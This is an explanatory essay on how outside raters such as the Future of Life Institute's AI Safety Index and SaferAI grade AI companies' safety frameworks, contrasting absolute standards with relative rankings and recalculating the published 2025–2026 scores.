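# Absolute Standards and Relative Rankings in Grading AI Companies on Safety

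## What it means to grade a company against a standard or against its peers

Several organisations publish grades for how well AI companies manage the dangers of the systems they build. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, came first with a C+. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, concluded from the same results that even the strongest companies were far from adequate. The news agency AFP reported both facts in Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). A reader can take the C+ as praise when comparing Anthropic with the eight competitors that did worse, or as a warning when comparing it with an absolute standard, by which a C+ is mediocre.

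### The companies and their safety frameworks

The nine are frontier AI developers. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines frontier systems as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition is relative, so membership of the group changes as the technology advances. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine using a public leaderboard of model capability from 11 April 2026. It also considered each company's continuing investment and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept the Chinese company DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time. Such choices affect a company's rank. The French company Mistral came ninth, one place behind DeepSeek, and would have come eighth with the same practices if the institute had dropped DeepSeek.

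Much of the grading concerns a company's safety framework, which is its published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its AI models. Alaga and colleagues divide these policies into four parts. OpenAI's policy, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes at length, shows how the parts connect.

Risk identification is the company's account of how its models could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI names, among other cases, a person with only basic technical training who uses a model to create a known biological or chemical threat. Risk assessment covers the tests for whether a model can give that kind of help. Risk mitigation covers how the company reduces the danger, and OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the capability level it calls "High" until safeguards have sufficiently done so. Risk governance determines who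 checks all this. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of the threats.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and by December 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with one. All twelve policies described safeguards for deployed models, but only eight set conditions under which the company would halt development. The Future of Life Institute reported that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Four of the nine companies in the index had no framework.

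California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but it leaves each developer to describe the thresholds it uses. Alaga and colleagues observed in 2024 that no universal standard for acceptable risk existed, so developers set their own. A company can therefore follow its own policy fully and still take risks that an outsider would not accept.

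### Why outsiders grade, and who does it

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, give several reasons for outsiders to grade companies' safety frameworks. Grading can expose shortcomings, as peer review does in science. Companies that want to look responsible may respond to a poor grade, or compete to be "best in class", which could start a race to the top. Regulators may later have to judge frameworks themselves and need time to learn how. Most members of the public cannot evaluate the technical claims, and a company may engage in "safety washing", presenting its framework as better than it is. The Future of Life Institute's short summary of its index emphasizes pressure on companies. Competition may reward profit over safety, and making safety practices visible and comparable should counter this by hurting the reputations of companies that do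 poorly.

These arguments about what grades could do call for different kinds of grade. A ranking alone can create reputational pressure, because nobody likes to come last. Finding a gap in safety practices requires a standard that describes what companies should do. For example, the institute's reviewers noted that no company ran human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Comparing the nine companies with one another could not have revealed this omission, because all nine share it.

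The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year, with letter grades from a panel of outside experts; the July 2026 edition had seven reviewers and 37 indicators. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates and ranks companies' published safety frameworks. Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, which evaluated what companies do to avert catastrophe, and a companion site, AI Safety Claims; he last updated both in September 2025. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models began its Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 and scores how much developers disclose, a narrower question than how safely they work.

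Some related work compares companies without grading them. METR lists which elements each company's policy contains, and the OECD, an intergovernmental body, published a report in September 2025 that brings together what companies disclosed under a voluntary G7 scheme. Alaga and colleagues offer a grading scheme for others to use and illustrate it with sample grades for five unnamed frameworks.

The raters also rely on one another's work. For the safety frameworks section of its index, the Future of Life Institute adopted SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though the institute's own reviewers did all the scoring. For technical research, it built on AI Lab Watch's tracking. Agreement between two of these scorecards about a company is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent investigations. The scorecards are also limited by what companies choose to disclose,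 and the institute concedes that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice.

### Absolute and relative grading

The standard terms for the two readings of Anthropic's C+ come from educational testing. In a 1963 *American Psychologist* article, Robert Glaser distinguished criterion-referenced measurement, which places a pupil on a scale of described levels of performance, from norm-referenced measurement, which compares the pupil with other pupils. He wrote that a criterion-referenced score shows a student's competence in a way "independent of reference to the performance of others" (quoted in Glass, 1976, *Standards and Criteria*).

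A driving test is criterion-referenced. The examiner has a list of manoeuvres and faults and passes anyone who drives well enough, so everyone or no one may pass on a given day. A competitive entrance exam with a hundred places is norm-referenced. The hundred best candidates get in however well or badly the whole field did, so each candidate's chances improve if a stronger one doesn't take the exam.

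An absolute standard is a fixed description of performance against which a rater grades each company, regardless of what the others do. Relative grading, or grading on a curve, makes a company's grade also depend on how the other companies perform. If a company's grade can fall because a competitor improves, even though its own practices haven't changed, the grading is relative.

Suppose a rater lists twenty practices, and three companies have nine, six and three of them in place. If the rater requires fifteen, all three fail. If the rater instead uses a curve that always gives the leader an A, the company with nine gets an A. If every company then doubles its count, to eighteen, twelve and six, the curve produces the same three grades, but the company with eighteen now passes the fixed requirement. Relative grades cannot show progress or decline that the whole industry shares.

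Grading on a curve has some merit. A raw score means little to someone who does not know how hard the test was, and Glass shows how easily even specialists misjudge this. Two items on an American reading test measured the same narrow skill, recognising the letters "ir" in a word, yet 56 percent of the second-graders in the reference sample answered one correctly and 88 percent the other. A requirement of eight out of ten would suit one kind of item and be quite wrong for the other. Other test-takers' results show how hard a test is. Similarly, competitors' results show what companies have already managed to do, but not whether that is enough.

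Glaser's term has since acquired a second, confusing meaning, because many people take the "criterion" to be the pass mark. Glaser mostly meant a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance, with a description of behaviour at each point, although he once wrote of minimum levels. Glass traces the change to other writers. Robert Mager told teachers in 1962 to state the minimum acceptable performance for every objective, and James Popham and a co-author equated "criterion" with "performance standard" in 1969. By 1976, four of the five papers at a conference session on criterion-referenced testing were about cut-offs.

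The older meaning is worth keeping because a rater can describe a scale of company practice, from very poor to excellent, without deciding where good enough begins. A cut score is the number at which one grade ends and the next starts. The adequacy line is the point at which a company's risk management is good enough for the risks the company creates, and it need not match any cut score.

An absolute and a relative judgment of the same company can differ without either being mistaken. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026 as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The Center for AI Safety announced it the same day in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Its signatories include Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger,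 one of the seven reviewers for the index that had ranked Anthropic first. The statement also attacks the company's lobbying and pursuit of power, so it covers more than a safety grade would, but signing it did not require anyone to retract the ranking. A few weeks earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still fall short of what the situation demands.

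### The company's own past

A rater can also compare a company with its own earlier results, which education researchers call ipsative assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64 points in July 2025, and a year later the company scored 2.66. Both scores are a C+, so by this measure Anthropic barely changed. Yet Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the newer results as a decline. Both can be right, because an average over many indicators can stay the same while a company drops one important commitment and improves elsewhere.

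Comparing grades over time also requires the indicators and reviewers to stay the same. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the institute kept 35 of its indicators, added two on major safety incidents and military use, and added one reviewer to the panel. A company could lose points on the new indicators for something it was already doing when the previous edition came out.

The speed of AI development also complicates grading. If a company's precautions stay the same while its models grow more dangerous, the company has not changed relative to its own past, but its precautions have become less adequate. Alaga and colleagues account for this by basing their grades partly on whether a company's effort is proportionate to the stakes. The same framework can therefore deserve a lower grade two years later, even though the wording of the grades has not changed.

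### Reference point and format

A rater decides separately what to compare the company with (the reference point) and how to present the result (the format). Most combinations are possible, but people often conflate the two decisions by treating letter grades as absolute and ranks as relative.

| Format | Reference point: a standard | Reference point: peers |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | C, because the company fits the written description of a C | A, because the top tenth of the group receives an A |
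| Number | 12 of 20 required practices in place | 80 percent of the best competitor's score |
| Maturity level | "Moderate", because a listed set of practices is in place | "Leader", because the company is in the top quarter |
| Rank | Third, after the rater sorts scores that each company earned against the standard | Third, after graders compare the companies in pairs |

University teachers often curve grades, and a curved letter looks the same on a transcript as an uncurved one. Readers have to check the method to learn how a grade was set. The Future of Life Institute states that its reviewers used scales "based on absolute performance standards rather than relative rankings". The results fit that description, since a curve would be unlikely to leave the leader with a C+. The institute still uses comparative language to explain Anthropic's lead, such as "relatively strong transparency".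 That is natural when explaining a ranking, but it is also a reminder that human graders who see nine companies side by side may find it hard to judge each one separately.

Unlike the other entries in the table, a rank conveys only order, however it was produced. The institute ranked Anthropic first by sorting scores that reviewers had given against a standard, and anyone with those scores can repeat the sorting. But a reader who knows only that a company came "first of nine" cannot tell whether it earned an A or a C+, or how far ahead of the runner-up it was. A rater that publishes absolute scores therefore also gives readers a ranking, whether or not it prints one.

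### What different readers want to know

A regulator mostly needs to know whether a company's practice is good enough. Alaga and colleagues distinguish rules that require a specific safety framework from rules that require only an acceptable level of risk. In both cases, a company that fails to meet the requirement can't defend itself by showing that a competitor is worse. A regulator with few inspectors might still use a ranking to decide which companies to inspect first.

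An engineer with offers from two developers, or a firm choosing a supplier after deciding to buy an AI system, needs to know only which company is better and by how much. But the firm must first decide whether to buy at all, and that decision is closer to the regulator's question of whether a company meets a standard. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) led with the low top grade rather than the company that earned it, and said the low grade raised questions about vendor governance and safety controls. If a hospital sets a minimum standard for its suppliers and every developer falls below it, knowing which one came first doesn't help the hospital.

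## How the scorecards define their scales

A grade shows how far a company is from a standard only if someone has written down what the grade means. Test designers call such a description an anchor. Most raters of AI companies have published their anchors, but these require quite different judgments. Some raters estimate how likely a company is to prevent a catastrophe, while others check how thoroughly it has described its plans.

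### Who grades what

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gather evidence about each company, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. The panellists receive a grading sheet of this evidence for each of six domains, such as Risk Assessment. For example, one sheet shows that Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products, while xAI's reward programme excludes problems with how its models behave. Each panellist decides which facts matter most and gives the company a single letter grade for the whole domain, with an optional plus or minus, rather than scoring each fact separately. Panellists grade only domains that match their expertise, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

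SaferAI scores individual criteria first and then adds up the results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues report how SaferAI staff scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, each with a checklist. To score well on risk tolerance, a framework must state the maximum risk the company is willing to accept for each type of danger, such as a number of deaths from biological weapons or an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two more reviewed all the results. SaferAI published a reason for each of the 780 scores, with supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

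A reader who disputes one of SaferAI's scores can therefore trace the disagreement to a passage in a company's policy. With the institute's domain grades, the reader can examine the same facts as the panel and read some of its comments, but can't see how any panellist weighed the facts.

The rubric by Alaga and colleagues falls between these two designs. Graders give each framework seven letter grades, one for each broad criterion, such as transparency or the likelihood that the company will comply with its own commitments. They use 21 indicators to guide their judgment, but Alaga and colleagues thought grading every indicator would often take too long.

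### What the top of each scale means

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition, an A for safety frameworks meant that the framework "virtually guarantees prevention of catastrophic risks". A B meant high confidence that it would prevent them, a C moderate confidence and a D low confidence. The Risk Assessment scale was similar, and an A required very high confidence that a company would detect dangerous capabilities in time to prevent significant harm.

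These anchors are strictly absolute, because a panellist could apply them to one company without knowing about any others. They are also hard to apply, because the panellist has to estimate from documents the probability that a policy will prevent a catastrophe.

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had rewritten the Risk Assessment scale. An A now requires comprehensive, "state-of-the-art" evaluations with strong validity, reproducibility and independent review. A grader can check these features of a company's practice more easily than the chance of a future failure. The requirement for independent review alone ruled out an A for every company, because the institute found none that had reported commissioning outside experts to verify its safety evaluations.

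But the new wording adds a comparison with peers to an otherwise absolute scale, because the state of the art is the best that anyone currently does. If one company invents a better test, the requirement rises for all the others, and if every company's tests are poor, the state of the art is poor too. The requirements for validity, reproducibility and independent review limit this effect because they do not depend on what competitors do.

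The rewritten scale also combines the quality of a company's evaluations with the danger of its models. An A requires both good evaluations and "no serious harm potential", a phrase that the 2025 edition used to grade a separate domain, Current Harms. If a company tests a model superbly and discovers that it could help someone build a weapon, the company meets the first requirement but not the second, and panellists have to decide for themselves which counts for more.

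In Alaga and colleagues' rubric, a framework earns an A on a criterion if it fully satisfies the criterion and any further improvement would be marginal. Their credibility criterion concerns how likely a framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it, and they deliberately did not tie it to existing best practice. They suggest that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe. If so, a company could adopt every practice that experts currently recommend and still be far from an A.

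The same paper does allow graders to look at peers for other purposes. For example, a grader may judge whether a commitment is feasible by checking whether another company has already carried out something similar. This use of comparison is sensible because it gives evidence of what is possible without making the best competitor the standard.

SaferAI's 100 percent is also an ideal. A company gets full marks on a criterion only if it meets "the highest possible standard". Stelling and colleagues adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They call the result an "aspirational benchmark" and say it does not describe current or achievable practice in the AI industry. They acknowledge that low scores are therefore partly due to where SaferAI put the top of the scale.

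AI Lab Watch also gave percentages. Stelling and colleagues compare its overall scores of 20 percent for Google DeepMind and 5 percent for Meta with SaferAI's 20 and 21 percent. SaferAI scored only the commitments in each company's framework, while AI Lab Watch covered many other safety practices, so the identical scores for Google DeepMind are percentages of different things and do not show agreement.

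Even within one scorecard, 100 percent has at least two plausible meanings. It could be everything a company could feasibly do today, or whatever would make the risks acceptable, even if nobody yet knows how to do it. A score of 20 percent is more damning under the first meaning, because the company has left undone most of what it could have done. Under the second, part of the shortfall may come from unsolved scientific problems, which would reflect less badly on the company but would still leave the public facing unacceptable risks.

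### What the middle means, and where good enough begins

The middle of a scale matters more in practice because no company is close to the top. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 anchors are inconsistent there. In the Current Harms domain, a C meant "adequate safety" and a D meant "inadequate safety". Yet the institute wrote in the same edition that a top overall grade of C+ showed that even the leaders fell short of adequate safety standards.

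The explanation is probably that a C meant different things in different domains. A C for a safety framework meant moderate confidence that it would prevent catastrophic risks, and few people would call that adequate when many lives are at stake. The overall grade is an average across domains and is defined only by a range of numbers. Readers can't tell from a C+ alone whether the institute considers a company adequate, so they have to rely on its commentary.

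Under the 2025 anchors for Current Harms, a D meant that the company controlled serious harms poorly. Readers used to American school grades may still assume that a D is a pass, because the institute calls an F a failing grade.

Alaga and colleagues come closer to marking an adequacy line. They divide their scale into six tiers, A to F with an E included, and describe the company's effort in each one relative to the stakes:

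- A: clearly commensurate with the stakes
- B: appears commensurate
- C: just short of commensurate
- D: not commensurate
- E: clearly not commensurate
- F: far from commensurate

B is therefore the lowest grade that counts as good enough under this rubric, whereas a C was also good enough under the institute's 2025 scale for Current Harms. Anyone who compares letters from the two schemes without reading how each defines its grades will misinterpret them.

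Tying grades to the stakes lets the standard rise with the danger, but it has weaknesses. The grades measure effort, and a company could work as hard as the stakes warrant and still fail to make its models safe. The difference between an A and a B also depends partly on how sure the grader feels, since effort that "appears" commensurate may be the same effort judged by a less certain grader. The paper warns that graders may struggle to tell the six tiers apart.

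SaferAI's middle scores measure something else again. Stelling and colleagues use seven steps:

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some sign of planning, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach, with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail and a mature approach |
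| 100% | An exemplary treatment of every aspect |

The steps are smaller near the ends because the authors thought it especially important to distinguish a company that ignores a practice from one that barely mentions it. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

SaferAI says it checks whether a company's framework describes the required processes, but cannot check whether those processes are well designed. A score of 50 percent therefore does not mean that a company has removed half the risk or come halfway to acceptable safety. A company could score well for defining clear thresholds for dangerous capabilities, even if it set them too high to catch the danger before releasing a model. The anchors refer repeatedly to "implementation", but SaferAI looked only at published frameworks, so a high score is much weaker evidence of thorough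 practice than of a thorough document.

The authors say that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. They do not say what score would indicate adequate risk management.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute showed its panellists relevant provisions from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and from laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois law, for instance, will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The institute told panellists to treat the provisions as context and apply their own judgment. It could have used them to set a minimum standard for adequate safety by requiring companies to meet such provisions to earn at least a C.

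This decision has some merit. Companies in different countries face different laws, and the Future of Life Institute had already conceded in 2025 that its method was "rather Western-centric". Laws can also set the bar too low, and a rater that only checked compliance could not take that into account. The drawback is that panellists have to supply part of the standard themselves, so two of them can read the same anchor and the same facts and still disagree about what a company needs to do for a C.

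### Combining many grades into one

The Future of Life Institute converts letters into the grade points that American universities use. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. It first averages the panellists' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition, for example, Anthropic's overall score was

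(2.5 + 2.8 + 2.15 + 1.0 + 3.7 + 3.7) ÷ 6 = 2.64.

The 1.0 was for Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The two scores of 3.7 were for governance and for sharing information. So strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. A company with five A's and an F in Existential Safety would average 3.33, a B+, despite having no credible plan for the most severe danger. If the institute capped the overall grade at the lowest domain grade, that company would fail. A cap would better reflect that one unmanaged risk can be enough to cause a catastrophe, but it would hide almost everything else about the companies.

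Panellists may weight the indicators within a domain as they like, but each domain counts equally toward the overall grade. In the 2026 edition, the ten Information Sharing indicators together count as much as the four Existential Safety indicators.

Averaging also treats the distances between letters as meaningful. Under the 2025 anchors for safety frameworks, moving from low to moderate confidence counts exactly as much as moving from high confidence to a virtual guarantee. Neighbouring grades mostly differ by 0.3 or 0.4 points, but a D- is worth 0.7 points more than an F, so a panellist's choice between those two grades has about twice the usual effect on the average.

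The last step converts the average back into a letter, and the published tables appear to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 in July 2026 was closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but was graded C+. OpenAI's 2.28 was just short of a C+, and the Future of Life Institute printed it as a C in the table but a C+ in the text beside it. This inconsistency shows how little the letter means near a cutoff, since the anchors don't distinguish a score of 2.28 from one of 2.30.

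SaferAI fixes its weights in advance. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition reproduced the whole scheme as it then stood, so a reader can work out what each practice was worth. One criterion covered a company's commitment to halt development if it cannot put the required safeguards in place. It made up 20 percent of a group of criteria, which made up 65 percent of one of the four dimensions, and each dimension counted for a quarter of the total:

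0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.0325.

A company that made no commitment to halt would therefore lose at most 3.25 points out of 100. This was about twice the average weight of a criterion, but many people would consider a willingness to stop more important than that. With more than sixty criteria, no single one can easily count for much. An overall percentage measures well how complete a framework is, but it can hide the absence of an essential commitment.

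Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade because it would lose important nuances. For example, a promise to train no new models until someone can prove them safe might score very well on their credibility criterion and very badly on feasibility, and an average would hide both results. They suggest reporting the average for each criterion and, where there is room, how much the graders disagreed. The individual grades from the institute's small panel are confidential, so readers of the index cannot tell whether a C came from general agreement or from a mixture of A's and F's.

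Letters and percentages can be compared directly for July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's panel graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's analysis as its evidence. SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework at 36 percent, a failing mark in most schools, and the panel gave it a C. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI scored 26, 22 and 19 percent, and all three received a D+. The institute attributes such differences to the panel's own weighting. The scales also measured different things. SaferAI's percentage compared a framework with an ideal checklist, while the panel's letter expressed confidence that the framework would prevent catastrophe, so 36 percent and a C, meaning moderate confidence, can both fairly describe the same document.

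### When a rater changes its scale

SaferAI used a scale from 0 to 5 for its first ratings, in 2024. It later switched to percentages and attached maturity levels to them, with names such as "weak" and "moderate". The percentages can show improvements too small to change a company's maturity level, while the names help readers interpret a number that would otherwise mean little. But the names also require a further judgment, because somebody has to decide where "weak" ends.

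Converting the old scores by treating 2 out of 5 as 40 percent would be a mistake, because SaferAI also changed what it scored. Stelling and colleagues explain that the 2024 ratings drew on all of a company's public documents, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models, while the newer ratings cover only safety frameworks. They wanted to score lasting commitments rather than things a company may have done once, and to avoid favouring large companies that publish more. They also found that the reports on individual models varied too much in detail to score consistently. These are good reasons, but a company with excellent research and a vague framework could lose points in the switch without having changed anything.

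The Future of Life Institute kept the same letter grades but changed their definitions. Anthropic received a C+ for Risk Assessment in both July 2025 and July 2026. In 2025, a C meant moderate confidence in detecting dangerous capabilities, "with concerning gaps". In 2026, it meant partial assessments with little external input and serious harms mostly under control. The repeated C+ is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's risk assessment stayed the same.

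### Levels

Some schemes sort companies or their practices into numbered levels instead of giving them letters or percentages. RAND, an American research organisation, defines security levels for AI developers by the kind of attacker a developer could stop from stealing its models. Each level therefore has a concrete meaning that does not depend on competitors. If every developer could stop an ordinary criminal but none could stop a determined government, all would be at the same level. The precautions required for each level can still change as attackers improve. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels in its safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it credit for this.

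*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI companies. The levels grade the audit rather than the company, based on how much confidence the audit's conclusions deserve, given what the auditors could see and how far they had to take the company's word.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. The authors describe this as the peak of current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at the two highest levels, and the authors propose research to make such audits possible.

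An audit at a high level could therefore conclude, with great confidence, that a company is unsafe. Readers could not tell from a press release about an "AAL-2 audit" what the audit had found, although the phrase sounds like a safety grade. The distinction would also be useful to the existing raters. The institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a C+ in its index is a judgment about a company and does not indicate how strong the evidence is. A second mark for the quality of the evidence would help readers distinguish a company that had proved its practices were mediocre from one that had disclosed too little to judge.

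Brundage and colleagues also recommend specific levels for companies to reach, whereas the percentage scales have no recommended score. They propose AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art, so companies with more capable systems should accept more scrutiny. These recommendations define how much auditing is adequate, but they don't define how safe a company must be to pass an audit.

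### Written scales and actual grading

Published anchors show what a rater intended, but graders may not have followed them. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 scale for Risk Assessment lists "no external review" under D and "little external input" under C. No company had reported an independent review of its safety evaluations, so a strict panellist could have given all nine a D or worse, but the top three received a C+. The panellists may have counted the outside testing that these companies allowed before releasing their models, which would be a reasonable reading. Or they may have wanted to separate the leaders from the rest, which would mean they were partly grading on a curve. The published documents are not enough to rule this out.

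SaferAI's reasoning is easier to check because it is public, but its scores also depend on judgment. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between 25 and 50 percent is not always sharp and that reasonable evaluators might disagree. They also reviewed scores for consistency across companies, which helps to apply one standard evenly but means that reviewers compared companies with one another while settling absolute scores.

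| Scheme | Reference point | Format | Published anchors | Adequacy line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Written standard, with a reference to the state of the art in Risk Assessment | Letters, averaged into a number and an overall letter | Yes, for domain grades; none for the overall letter | Not marked; an F counts as failing |
| SaferAI, in Stelling and colleagues | Ideal drawn from other high-risk industries | Weighted percentage | Yes, for seven steps | Not marked |
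| Alaga and colleagues | Written criteria and the stakes | Seven separate letters | Yes, for six tiers | Implied between B and C |
| Brundage and colleagues | What auditors can verify | Four levels of confidence in an audit | Yes | Recommended levels for audits, none for company safety |

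## What the published scores show under each reading

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave nine companies scores from 0.33 to 2.66 out of a possible 4.3. All nine did badly against the scale, but comparing them with one another shows two groups, with three companies at 2.01 or above and six at 1.32 or below. The table also gives the institute's December 2025 scores. Its last column is a recalculation, explained below.

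| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Printed letter, July 2026 | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

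The calculations in this section are original unless a source is named, and anyone can repeat them from the published figures.

### The nine companies on a curve

Suppose the institute had given an A to every company at least one standard deviation above the average. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The nine scores add up to 11.47, so the average is 1.27. The squared distances from that average add up to 5.72, which gives a standard deviation of

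√(5.72 ÷ 9) = 0.80.

The cut score for an A is therefore 1.27 + 0.80 = 2.07. Anthropic and OpenAI get an A, and Google DeepMind just misses one.

Removing the three companies that got an F leaves six with an average of 10.02 ÷ 6 = 1.67 and a standard deviation of √(2.85 ÷ 6) = 0.69. This raises the cut score to 2.36, so OpenAI loses its A even though its own score has not changed.

A rater could unintentionally cause something close to this. The institute kept DeepSeek as an exception and wanted at least one European company, so a slightly different selection rule would have left out both DeepSeek and Mistral. The cut score would then have been 2.26, and OpenAI would have kept its A by 0.02 points.

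The same curve applied to the December scores also gives an A only to Anthropic and OpenAI. The curved grades correctly show that little changed at the top, but they don't show the decline in scores below it. The average for the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, mostly because xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point.

Ranks can mislead in the same way. The Future of Life Institute reported that Meta had improved from sixth place to fourth, and Meta did gain 0.22 points. But it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai had both dropped below that.

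OpenAI took the lead from Anthropic in Risk Assessment in July 2026, even though both companies' grades in that domain fell from a B to a C+. Changes to the written scale may explain part of the drop, but a reader who learned only that OpenAI "now leads" would probably assume that its grade had gone up.

### Rounding to a letter

The institute appears to round its averages down. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine grades and cut the number of F's from three to one. DeepSeek's 0.47, for example, is closer to a D- (0.7) than to an F (0). Mistral's 0.33 would remain an F because it is slightly closer to 0.

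The institute used the three F's, one each from the United States, China and Europe, to argue that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". With the other rounding rule, only the European company would have failed. The institute could not then have cited an F from each region, but the low scores in all three would still support its conclusion.

Rounding down makes sense if a letter grade is a threshold that a company has to reach, and rounding to the nearest letter makes sense if the grade is shorthand for the average.

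OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C shows that a small drop in score can change a letter grade when it crosses a cutoff. The scorecard marks the change with a downward arrow, but OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, from just above the 2.3 needed for a C+ to just below it. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but both companies kept their letter grades.

A change of 0.03 could come from very few judgments. In December, the Future of Life Institute required at least three panellists to grade each domain. With exactly three, OpenAI's overall score would rest on eighteen letters. If two of those letters were one step lower, such as a B- instead of a B, the overall score would fall by

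(2 × 0.3) ÷ 18 = 0.033.

If all seven of the July panellists had graded every domain, it would take about four such changes among 42 letters.

OpenAI's domain grades changed much more than its total. Its grades fell in Risk Assessment, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing, but rose in Current Harms and Existential Safety, so the changes nearly cancelled out. The single arrow doesn't show these changes or how small the overall change was.

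### Averaging letters

Letter grades have an order but no fixed distances between them, so the institute's averages depend on the distances set by American grade points. A different set of numbers in the same order would fit the written definitions equally well, so it is worth checking which results would stay the same if those numbers were used.

The next table lists each company's six domain letters from July 2026, sorted from best to worst.

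| Company | Domain letters, best to worst | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+, B, B-, B-, C+, D+ | B- |
| OpenAI | B-, C+, C+, C, C, D+ | Between C+ and C |
| Google DeepMind | B-, C+, C, C, C-, D | C |
| Meta | C-, D+, D+, D+, D-, F | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | C-, D, D-, D-, F, F | D- |
| Z.ai | C-, D, D-, F, F, F | Between D- and F |
| xAI | D, D, D-, F, F, F | Between D- and F |
| DeepSeek | D-, D-, F, F, F, F | F |
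| Mistral | D-, F, F, F, F, F | F |

Each letter in a company's row is at least as good as the letter in the same position in the row below. The institute's ranking therefore does not depend on its choice of grade points, as long as better letters get higher values and every domain counts equally.

The one exception is that the institute placed Z.ai above Alibaba Cloud, by 0.88 to 0.87, although Alibaba Cloud had the same letter in five domains and a better one in the sixth. The decimal scores behind the letters must have made up the difference. A 0.01 gap that doesn't show up in the letters is a poor reason to prefer one company to the other.

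Changes over time are less robust than the ranking. OpenAI's domain grades in December, from best to worst, were B, B, C+, C+, C-, and D. By July, the grades in its best domains had fallen and those in its two weakest had risen. This is a slight decline in grade points, but a reader who thinks the worst-managed risk matters most could reasonably call it an improvement. The same is true of Anthropic, which dropped one grade step in its best domain and gained one in its weakest.

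The middle grade, or median, avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the letters. It would give Anthropic a B-, better than its published C+, because the median is not affected by how bad the worst grade is. That is a serious drawback for a safety rating. Anthropic's worst grade, a D+, was for Existential Safety.

### Scores crowded at the bottom

Six of the nine companies received an F for Existential Safety in July 2026, and the best grade was a D+. This is a floor effect, in which the scale stops distinguishing between companies because most of them are at the bottom. Although Meta and Mistral both got an F, the reviewers noted that Meta had started to engage with the risks of frontier AI, while Mistral's leadership consistently played them down.

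The floor effect also changes how much each domain affects the ranking. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, but it can separate companies only as far as their grades in it differ. Grades for Existential Safety ran from F to D+, a range of 1.3 points, while those for Governance and Accountability ran from F to B, or 3.0 points. Existential Safety covers the most severe danger, but its range was the narrowest of the six domains, so it could do the least to separate companies in the ranking.

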